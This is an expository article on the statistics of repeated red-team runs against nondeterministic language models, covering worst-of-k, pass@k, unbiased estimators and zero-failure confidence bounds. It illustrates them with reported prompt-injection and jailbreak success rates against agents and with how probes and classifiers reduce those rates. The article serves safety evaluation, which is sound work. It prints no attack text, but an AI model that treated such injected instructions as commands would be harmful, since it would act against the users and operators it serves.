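# Statistical assurance from repeated red-team runs on nondeterministic AI models

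## Why the same test can give different results

Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it on purpose. An AI red team writes prompts or sets up tasks meant to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. For example, a model might give instructions for a crime, or an agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or a command line) might leak a private file. Each fixed test situation is a scenario, and each execution of the model on it is a run. A judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, compares the output with a written definition of harm and labels the run a failure or not.

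Ordinary software mostly gives the same output for the same input, so one passed test is usually enough to show that it handles that input correctly. A language model, however, can refuse a request a thousand times and comply the next time. A clean result, meaning a test with no recorded failure, is therefore evidence about how often the model fails, but it cannot show that the model never fails. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and on what made them differ.

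### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software around the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two tokens, so if a token that opens a refusal is favored 99 to 1 over another token, it becomes favored 9,801 to 1. At T = 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. One unlikely token early in an answer can change much of what follows, because every later token depends on it.

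Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but often it does not. Horace He traced the main cause in 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the total: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the change in rounding can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and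 8 as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly: in a separate timing test, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the chips also change the output, most of all in models that reason at length before they answer.

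Agents add variation from outside the model. Searches return results in a different order, tools take longer or shorter to respond, and an early choice of tool changes the steps that follow. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, adds that companies do not fully expose the software behind their hosted models, so an agent may vary even when every visible setting stays fixed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on coding tasks. The study ran twelve configurations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each over the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a configuration's best and worst passes. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The experiment counted solved tasks, not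 harms, but the mechanism is the same for both.

The system under test may also change during testing. Cohere warns in its documentation page *predictable outputs* that "under-the-hood" updates may invalidate a seed, the number that fixes the random draws. There is little public evidence on how often providers make such changes without notice, but announced changes are easier to find. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list two from the autumn that did not change model names. In October, its hosted agents could no longer fetch web addresses that had not already appeared in the session, a measure against data theft. In November, the company listed three older models whose text carries a watermark. A team that tested these agents for data leaks from September to late October would have combined results from two different systems under one name.

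The model that judges the answers can also be inconsistent. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used a Claude model to label answers to harmful prompts as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Where all five answers to a prompt were byte-identical, the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 sets from Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 from Llama 3.1 8B. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

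### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Setting the temperature to zero can reduce the variation between runs but doesn't remove it, so running each scenario once is still not enough. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four small models with five seeds each. At temperature zero, 5 to 12% of the prompts changed label between seeds, depending on the model, compared with 13 to 24% at temperature 1. Some of those changes came from the judge. Temperature zero seems to help even less with agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the spread between passes never shrank at temperature zero and sometimes grew.

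Even if engineers removed all numerical noise, a thousand runs of a scenario at temperature zero would give identical results and so count as only one observation. They would also measure the wrong quantity, because the failure rate at temperature zero can differ from the rate at temperature 1. Suppose two scenarios each have a single-token answer, which is harmful with probability 0.01 in the first and 0.4 in the second. At temperature 1, the average failure rate is 20.5%. At temperature zero, the model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. That token is safe in both scenarios, so the measured rate is zero. If the second probability were 0.6 instead, the average would be 30.5% at temperature 1 and 50% at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) reports a similar objection from Miller, that lowering the temperature may bias the estimate or merely move the variation from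 within scenarios to between them. The bias is a particular problem for red-teaming because greedy decoding tends to hide rare failures.

Some real agents show the shift too. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. Another showed no detectable difference between temperature 0.2 (63.5%) and zero (63.8%). A tester therefore cannot assume that results at temperature zero hold at other temperatures.

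Many users cannot set the temperature to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value but the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), and Anthropic warned in October that Claude Haiku 5.5 can do the same. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of its model kimi-k2.6, and a developer's post in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an OpenAI error message that allows only the value 1. Where users can change the temperature, Anthropic gives 1.0 as the default and cautions that even 0.0 will not make results fully deterministic. Repeating the test at the settings the product ships with makes more sense than relying on temperature zero.

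### Two draws: the scenario and the output

Chance enters a red-team result at two points. The tester samples scenarios from all those the test could have included, and the model then produces one of many possible outputs for each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, observe that most safety evaluations use large, varied sets of prompts but sample only one or a few outputs per prompt.

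*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the second draw by a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour in question. For a red team, this is the chance that a single run of a given scenario ends in failure. A scenario with an elicitation probability of 0.002 fails once in 500 runs on average. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.998^25, or about 95%, in 25 runs, and still 13.5% in 1,000 runs.

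Two pools of 1,000 scenarios can have the same average failure rate, 0.2%, and still give different test results. In the first pool, every scenario fails in 0.2% of runs. In the second, ten scenarios fail in 20% of runs and the other 990 never fail. A tester who picks one scenario at random and runs it 1,000 times has an 86% chance of seeing a failure in the first pool but only about a 1% chance in the second, because the scenario is unlikely to be one of the ten that can fail. If the tester instead runs all 1,000 scenarios once each, the chance is 86% in the first pool and 89% in the second.

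Real pools are probably closer to the second kind. When Larsen sorted prompts by topic for one model, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material got unstable labels over 20 answers, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

### Ten thousand samples per request

An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much a single output can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five open-weight models without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Each model gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored every answer between 0 and 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

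| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, that is a rise from one request to about 56. The order of the models can also change. With few samples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this was no longer true after 1,000 samples per request.

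The right-hand column counts a request if at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of answers. The two columns differ in both temperature and number of answers, so repetition alone does not account for the whole gap, although the count rose steadily as the samples at temperature 1 accumulated.

Judge errors are a more serious worry. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of safe requests sampled 10,000 times each. The Olmo figure limits the likely size of this problem, because a false-alarm rate much above 2 in 100,000 would by itself have produced more than 17.9%. At that rate, false alarms would explain only a minor part of the Llama result. But Larsen's judge was far noisier on one model's answers than on another's, so the limit may not apply to other models. The five models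 are also small by the standards of late 2026, and their rates are no guide to those of current frontier models. With frontier models too, a request can look safe after one answer, or after a hundred, and still have an elicitation probability above zero. Measuring such probabilities by repetition alone takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, which takes less because it samples from an altered model that fails more often and then reweights the results.

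### The binomial model

To get from a count of failures to a statement about a rate, a tester needs a model of how the count arises. The standard choice is the binomial. If each of n runs fails with probability p, the chance of exactly x failures is

C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x runs out of n. For a clean result x is 0, and the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n, the expression behind the 95% and 13.5% above.

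The statistical model assumes that p is the same for every run and that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds for another. Token sampling with fresh random numbers satisfies both assumptions as long as the scenario and the system stay fixed. The assumptions also hold across different scenarios if the tester draws a new one at random for every run, because each run then has the same chance of failure, equal to the average elicitation probability of the pool. But if the tester runs each scenario many times, those runs share whatever is peculiar to the scenario and are no longer independent draws from the pool.

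An update halfway through the runs breaks the first assumption, and the pooled count then mixes results from two systems, one of which no longer exists. Server load can have a subtler effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical effects shift token probabilities above temperature zero too, noticeably for those between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1, but a rare failure can still depend on a token in the middle range. If the load varies at random from run to run, p includes its average effect. If the tester sends all the runs in one burst at three in the morning, they share a load condition that daytime users may never encounter.

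### What a 95% upper confidence bound means

When a test finds no failures, the best single estimate of the failure rate is zero, but that shouldn't be taken as the true rate. An upper confidence bound is more useful. The "95%" in a 95% bound describes the fixed procedure used to calculate it from the test data. Whatever the true failure rate is, the procedure will give a bound at or above it in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole test.

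Suppose a tester makes 300 independent runs and, if all are clean, reports that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the report is false, but only 0.99^300, or 4.9%, of such tests come out clean. Clean results are even rarer if the true rate is higher, and the report is true if the rate is lower. So the tester makes a false report in fewer than 5% of repetitions of the 300-run test, without assuming anything beforehand about how safe the model is.

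The probability that a system's failure rate is below 1% after 300 clean runs depends on what one believed before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%. This is a Bayesian probability, a degree of belief about this particular system. If 90 of every 100 systems sent for testing fail in 1% of runs and the other 10 never fail, about 4.4 of the 90 will pass 300 runs clean, along with all 10 of the others. A system with a clean result then still has a 31% chance of being one that fails in 1% of runs. If the systems had split evenly, that chance would be about 5%, even though the data and the bound would be the same. A reviewer who wants a probability for the system at hand has to supply the starting beliefs and defend them.

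### The example campaign

The example campaign is a hypothetical test that illustrates these choices. A red team writes 400 scenarios and runs each one 25 times on the same model, for a total of 10,000 runs. The judge records no failures.

The result is weak evidence about any single scenario, because a scenario that fails in 5% of runs still has a 28% chance of passing all 25. It is much stronger evidence about the 400 scenarios together, but its exact strength depends on whether the 10,000 runs are independent and on how many failures the judge would have missed.

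## Choosing what to report: single attempts, pass@k and worst-of-k

Suppose one of the 10,000 runs in the example campaign had failed. The red team could report a failure rate of 0.01% per run, or 0.25% per scenario, because one of the 400 scenarios failed at least once. Both figures would be correct, and the choice of headline figure depends on who will use the system and how many tries they get.

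### Matching the number to the question

An ordinary user who asks once faces the per-run failure rate, averaged over the requests that users make. An attacker can often repeat a request until it works, so the relevant measure is worst-of-k, which counts a scenario as failed if at least one of k runs fails. A company that has an agent handle the same kind of task every day needs it to be safe every time, so the company should look at the chance that all k runs are safe.

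For a single scenario with elicitation probability p and independent runs, each of these has a short formula. The third column uses p = 5% and k = 10.

| Number | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run failure rate | p | 5% | How often does one request go wrong? |
| Worst-of-k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 40% | Will an attacker with k tries succeed? |
| All k safe | (1 − p)^k | 60% | Will the system hold up k times in a row? |
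| At least one of k safe | 1 − p^k | almost 100% | Will k tries include one good answer? |

The value in the bottom row is within about one part in ten trillion of certainty, yet an attacker with ten tries would get at least one harmful answer from the same model 40% of the time. It is the wrong number for safety because one harmful answer is a failure even if the model refuses the other nine attempts.

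Pass@k became common because it is the right number for some other purposes. In 2021, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used it to score Codex, a model that writes programs. It measures the chance that at least one of k programs passes a set of tests, which suits programming because a user can run the tests and discard the programs that fail. In 2024, tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. This suits customer service because a customer whose refund is mishandled isn't helped by other runs that would have succeeded.

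In red-teaming, pass@k and pass^k are ambiguous unless the report specifies whether a success is a successful attack or a safe answer. If it is a successful attack, pass@k is the same as worst-of-k, which is 40% in the example. If it is a safe answer, pass@k in the example is almost 100% and pass^k is 60%.

### Estimating worst-of-k from the runs already made

A team that has run a scenario n times and recorded c failures can estimate worst-of-k for any k up to n without running anything else. Think of the n outcomes as cards, with c of them marked as failures, and deal a hand of k cards at random. If the runs were independent and the system did not change, any k of them are a fair sample of k attempts. There are C(n, k) possible hands, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no failure. The share of hands with at least one failure is therefore

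1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the formula that Chen and colleagues used for pass@k. With 25 runs, one failure and k = 10, it gives 40%, because the one marked card lands in a hand of ten with probability 10/25.

The estimator is unbiased: if the team repeated the whole 25-run test many times, the estimates would average to the true worst-of-10. This is because any fixed set of ten runs, such as the first ten, contains a failure with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^10, and the estimator is the fraction of all such sets that contain a failure.

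A tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate, 1/25 or 4%, straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k. This gives 33.5% instead of 40%. The shortcut is too low on average, which is easiest to see when the true p is known. Suppose it is 4%, so that the true worst-of-10 is 33.5%. The shortcut is then exactly right when one run in 25 fails, but the number of failures varies from test to test:

| Failures in 25 runs | Share of tests | Shortcut | Unbiased estimate |
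|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 33.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 56.6% | 65.0% |
| 3 or more | 7.6% | 72% or more | 80% or more |
| Average over all tests | | 28.9% | 33.5% |

The curve 1 − (1 − p)^10 rises steeply, then levels off, so one failure too few lowers the shortcut by 33.5 points, while one too many raises it by only 23. Averaging over 400 scenarios would shrink the random error in both columns, but the shortcut would still be almost five points too low. A single scenario's estimate is very noisy with either method, since more than a third of the tests would put it at zero.

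The method stops at k = n because it draws k runs without replacement from the n available. With 25 runs, no other formula can give an unbiased estimate for k = 30 either. The average of any estimate based on 25 runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most 25, while 1 − (1 − p)^30 has degree 30, so the two cannot agree for every p. Going beyond n requires an assumption about how elicitation probabilities vary between scenarios, which makes the result a forecast.

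### One set of runs, several headlines

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model, gives prompt injection results both per attempt and per scenario. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In the coding test, an automated attacker called Shade, built by the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With thinking on (the model reasons before it acts) and without Anthropic's additional safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

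A reader could not have worked out the worst-of-200 figure from the overall rate. If every scenario had an elicitation probability of 0.56%, each would have a 67% chance of failing within 200 attempts, and about 27 of the 40 would fail. Only 13 did, and that gap is far too large for chance, so some scenarios must be much easier to break than others. The shortcut formula therefore tends to overestimate worst-of-k when applied to one rate pooled over unequal scenarios, though it tends to underestimate it when applied to each scenario's own noisy rate.

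The computer-use test, in which the agent works through a graphical screen, is an extreme case. With thinking on and no added safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, whereas equal success rates would predict successes in about nine. Because the successes can be traced to a scenario, a reader can compute worst-of-k for any k up to 200. At k = 10, the unbiased estimator gives 55% for that scenario and zero for the other 13, an average of 3.9%. The same 2,800 attempts can therefore be reported as a success rate of 0.5%, 3.9% or 7.1%, depending on whether the attacker gets one try, ten or 200. The 3.9% figure assumes that the order of the attempts does not matter, which would be wrong if the attacker improved between attempts. A reader cannot do this calculation for the coding results, because the card does not break down the successes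 by scenario.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives only a per-run figure. The company sent 61 malicious requests to its coding agent ten times each, and Opus 5 refused in 89% of runs, so about 67 of the 610 runs did not end in a refusal. Those 67 could come from as few as seven requests that the model almost never refused, or be spread over all 61. In the second case, an attacker with ten tries could succeed with any request on the list.

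The card also gives results by number of attempts for a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark uses attacks that people wrote in a red-teaming competition. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate at 15 attempts is about half the 38% expected if attacks were equally likely to succeed in every case, so its failures were also concentrated in some cases.

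The gap between one attempt and many can be much wider. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In computer use with thinking on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. With safeguards on, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, practically all scenarios would have been breached within 40 attempts, so about a fifth of them were much harder than the rest. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded even after 200 attempts, a difference that a single figure for "prompt injection" would have hidden.

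### How the choice of k changes a ranking

Success rates can grow with k at different paces, so a ranking of attacks or models at k = 1 may not hold at larger k. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They use ASR@N, another name for worst-of-k, to mean the share of harmful requests that an attacker breaks within N attempts. They tested two published attacks, Augmentation and ADV-LLM, on GPT-4.1-mini with requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Augmentation had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM at one attempt but a higher one at 15.

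A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose one attack always works on 30% of scenarios and never on the rest, while a second works on every scenario but only in 10% of attempts. On a single attempt, the first attack succeeds in 30% of scenarios and the second in 10%. The first stays at 30% however many attempts are made, but the second reaches 34% by the fourth attempt and 79% by the fifteenth. A defender who ranked the two by single attempts would prepare for the wrong one if the product let attackers keep retrying.

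The ranking of models can change for the same reason, as it did for the Llama and Qwen models that Angell and colleagues sampled thousands of times. It also changes in the computer-use test in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. Two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with five against Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 did better by that count. Opus 5 did better by worst-of-200, because all five successes against it were in one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios. Anthropic considers two and five too close to tell apart, which is reasonable, and the difference between one scenario and two is no more informative.

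A very large k can also hide real differences. For the September card, Gray Swan ran a stronger version of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios. It broke Opus 5 in all 40, so the worst-of-200 result was the same with and without probes, which are detectors that check incoming content for injected instructions. However, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 91% to 18%, which matters a great deal if the attacker gets only one or two tries before someone notices. Reporting success at several values of k avoids this problem.

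### When two attack success rates are comparable

Two teams can use the same k and still measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities that the rates estimate. Each probability depends on the population of harmful goals, the criterion for success, the conditions under which the attacker works and the way results are combined. The second is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate must measure its underlying probability well.

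Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, while an established attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. The new attack drew 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the one to be judged, whereas GCG drew only one response. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken Huang and colleagues' comparison to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

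Huang and colleagues varied the sampling settings and concluded that some made the model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per request at each of 49 settings. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the worst-of-49 success rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average hardly changed, but worst-of-49 rose because a small chance of success on each try often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

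A study that reports worst-of-k for a new attack should also report the result of sending each request k times without the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may come from repetition.

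The same 160 requests also illustrate poor validity. Some asked for things that no provider forbids, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such a list is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's can also make their success rates appear to differ when they don't.

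### The same model in two system cards

Opus 5 appears in both of Anthropic's cards, so its results show how much a figure can vary with the test. All figures below are with thinking on and without probes.

| Claude Opus 5 | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, share of attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% |
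| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use, share of attempts | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Gray Swan had enlarged its benchmark from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. When one of these classifiers suspects a cyberattack, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5, so the September figure describes a combination of two models. Opus 4.8 answered even more of the coding requests meant for Fable 5.1, 95%. Attacks in that test succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and 31 of 40 scenarios, but none succeeded in the 369 attempts that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure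 is the relevant one for users of the product, because they get the combination. A researcher who wants to know how robust Fable 5.1 itself is needs the result from the 369 attempts.

Gray Swan found that the July card also mislabelled runs of the newest Claude models as "without thinking" when they had used thinking. In computer use, Opus 5's reported rate without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, after the correction.

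A comparison between models should therefore stay within one card. On the September benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15, compared with 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Opus 5. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the 2.0% from July would make the improvement look much smaller than it was. The counts behind the percentages also matter, because Fable 5.1's results come from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The newer card for November's Fable 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has its own section on prompt injection.

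Comparisons between companies are harder. In the September card, the most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but it tested the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. Models targeted in the competition also tend to do worse because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic left them out of the September comparison. The gap is large enough that Claude's lead on this benchmark is probably real, but these are Gray Swan's measurements as Anthropic reports them, and they don't show what the other companies measure or disclose themselves.

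### What a report needs to state

A report should first specify the unit, because "a success rate of 2%" can refer to runs or to scenarios. The two rates differed by a factor of 13 in the computer-use test above. The report should give both counts and identify the exact system that produced them, including its safeguards, fallback models and thinking setting.

The second is k, which should reflect how many attempts a real attacker would get. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get 200 attempts at a known target, since repetition makes detection more likely. Its browser test allows only ten attempts per scenario, so the scenario counts from that test cannot be compared with those from the coding test, although both appear under the same column heading.

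Readers also need to know the retry rule, which is what the attacker does between attempts. The attacker may send the same text again in a new session, switch to a different attack, or rewrite the attack after reading the model's answer. An attacker who learns from each answer is usually more dangerous than one who repeats the same text, and the formulas for independent runs do not apply to such an attacker's attempts.

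Many teams stop running a scenario once it has failed. This saves money and doesn't affect worst-of-25, since one failure settles the result, but it inflates the per-run failure rate. Take a scenario that fails half the time. Half of such tests would stop after one run and show a failure rate of 100%, a quarter would stop after two runs and show 50%, and so on. The average rate across these tests would be 69%. The unbiased estimator above also assumes that the team fixed n in advance.

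The last item is aggregation, which is how the report combines scenarios into one number. It may weight scenarios equally or by how common each is in real use. The most useful addition is a table of the number of runs and failures for each scenario, which lets readers compute worst-of-k for any k up to n. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success were often ambiguous, and that later corrections were often impossible without detailed logs. They had to rerun experiments for their own case study.

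If the red team in the example campaign chose 25 runs per scenario in advance and started every run of a scenario in a new session with the same text, it could report no recorded failures in 10,000 runs or in 400 scenarios, with every scenario weighted equally. Its estimate of worst-of-k would be zero for every k from 1 to 25, but it would have no estimate for an attacker with 100 tries.

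## Bounding the failure rate after few or no failures

The simplest upper confidence bound for the example campaign assumes that its 10,000 runs are independent and share the same chance of failure, p.

### The zero-failure bound

Under that assumption, all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.1%, a campaign of 10,000 runs would come out clean only about once in 22,000 repetitions, so a clean result is strong evidence against that rate. If p were 0.01%, the campaign would come out clean 37% of the time, so that rate remains quite possible. The 95% bound lies in between, at the rate where a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

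(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials, which often record no side effects. For the example campaign it gives 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 runs. If the product handles a million runs a day, it could still fail 300 times a day even though the campaign found no failures.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that drug regulators now call for it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons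 reporting series of operations without a death, but only for series of more than 30 patients. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example, which concerns dyes that radiologists inject before taking images. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one caused none in 167 patients, but the upper bound on its risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk. The old dye would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients. It would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to show that the new dye was no worse. A red team is in the same position when it finds no failures in a small test of a new model, after an older model failed at a low known rate.

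### Planning the number of runs

A team can also use the formula in reverse to find that it needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) clean runs, rounded up, to support a bound of p with 95% confidence. The table also shows the number of runs needed if one fails, and the number of clean runs needed for 99% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs, 95% | Runs with one failure, 95% | Clean runs, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
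| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 4.6 million |

Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. The example campaign would have to be 300 times as large to rule out more than one failure a day for a model that runs a million times a day.

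A good model can easily fail such a test. A model that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. A model that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance. This second model's chance of passing rises to 92% if the team makes 473 runs and allows one failure, which may be worth the extra runs. However, the team has to choose the plan in advance. If it starts with 299 runs and continues to 473 only when it sees one failure, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% gets two chances to pass, and it will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

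Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than setting an upper bound on it. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should be relative to the rate, since a margin of one percentage point is useless when the rate is 0.1%. By the standard formula, estimating the rate to within 50% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes enough runs to produce about 15 failures, or roughly 15,000 runs at a rate of 0.1%.

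### No successful attack in 129 browser scenarios

The July system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which no attacks succeeded, whether the model ran with or without thinking. Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, using prompt injection attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The agent ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, with a set of safeguards called auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A program inside each scenario checked whether the attack had worked.

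With no failures in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.3%, so an attacker with ten attempts might still succeed in up to one in 44 scenarios like these. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower the bound to 0.23%, but this assumes that the ten attempts at each scenario were independent, which is doubtful because successes often cluster in Anthropic's other tests. The results with and without thinking can't be combined into 258 scenarios, because both used the same 129.

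Anthropic also chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, rather than drawing them at random, so they are probably harder than everyday browsing. The bound strictly applies only to a hypothetical pool of scenarios from which these 129 could have been a random sample.

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is therefore too strong, although the article does say that the zero result depends on auto mode. Without safeguards, attackers broke Opus 5 in 11 scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off. Auto mode accounts for much of the zero result. With thinking on, it also cut the number of broken scenarios from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Claude Mythos 5.

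### When one or more runs fail

Opus 4.8's single broken scenario calls for a more general method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Their upper bound after x failures is the rate at which a result of x or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. In symbols, it is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x.

With x = 0, only (1 − p)^n remains on the left, so the zero-failure bound is a special case.

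For Opus 4.8, n is 129 and x is 1. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of no failures is 2.0% and the chance of exactly one is 7.8%, for a total of 9.8%. At 4%, the total is 3.3%, so the bound lies between these two rates. The total reaches 5% at a rate of about 3.6%, which is the bound. Opus 5's bound was 2.3%, but the two results differ by a single scenario and are no evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when auto mode is on. The evidence that Opus 5 is more robust comes from the test without safeguards.

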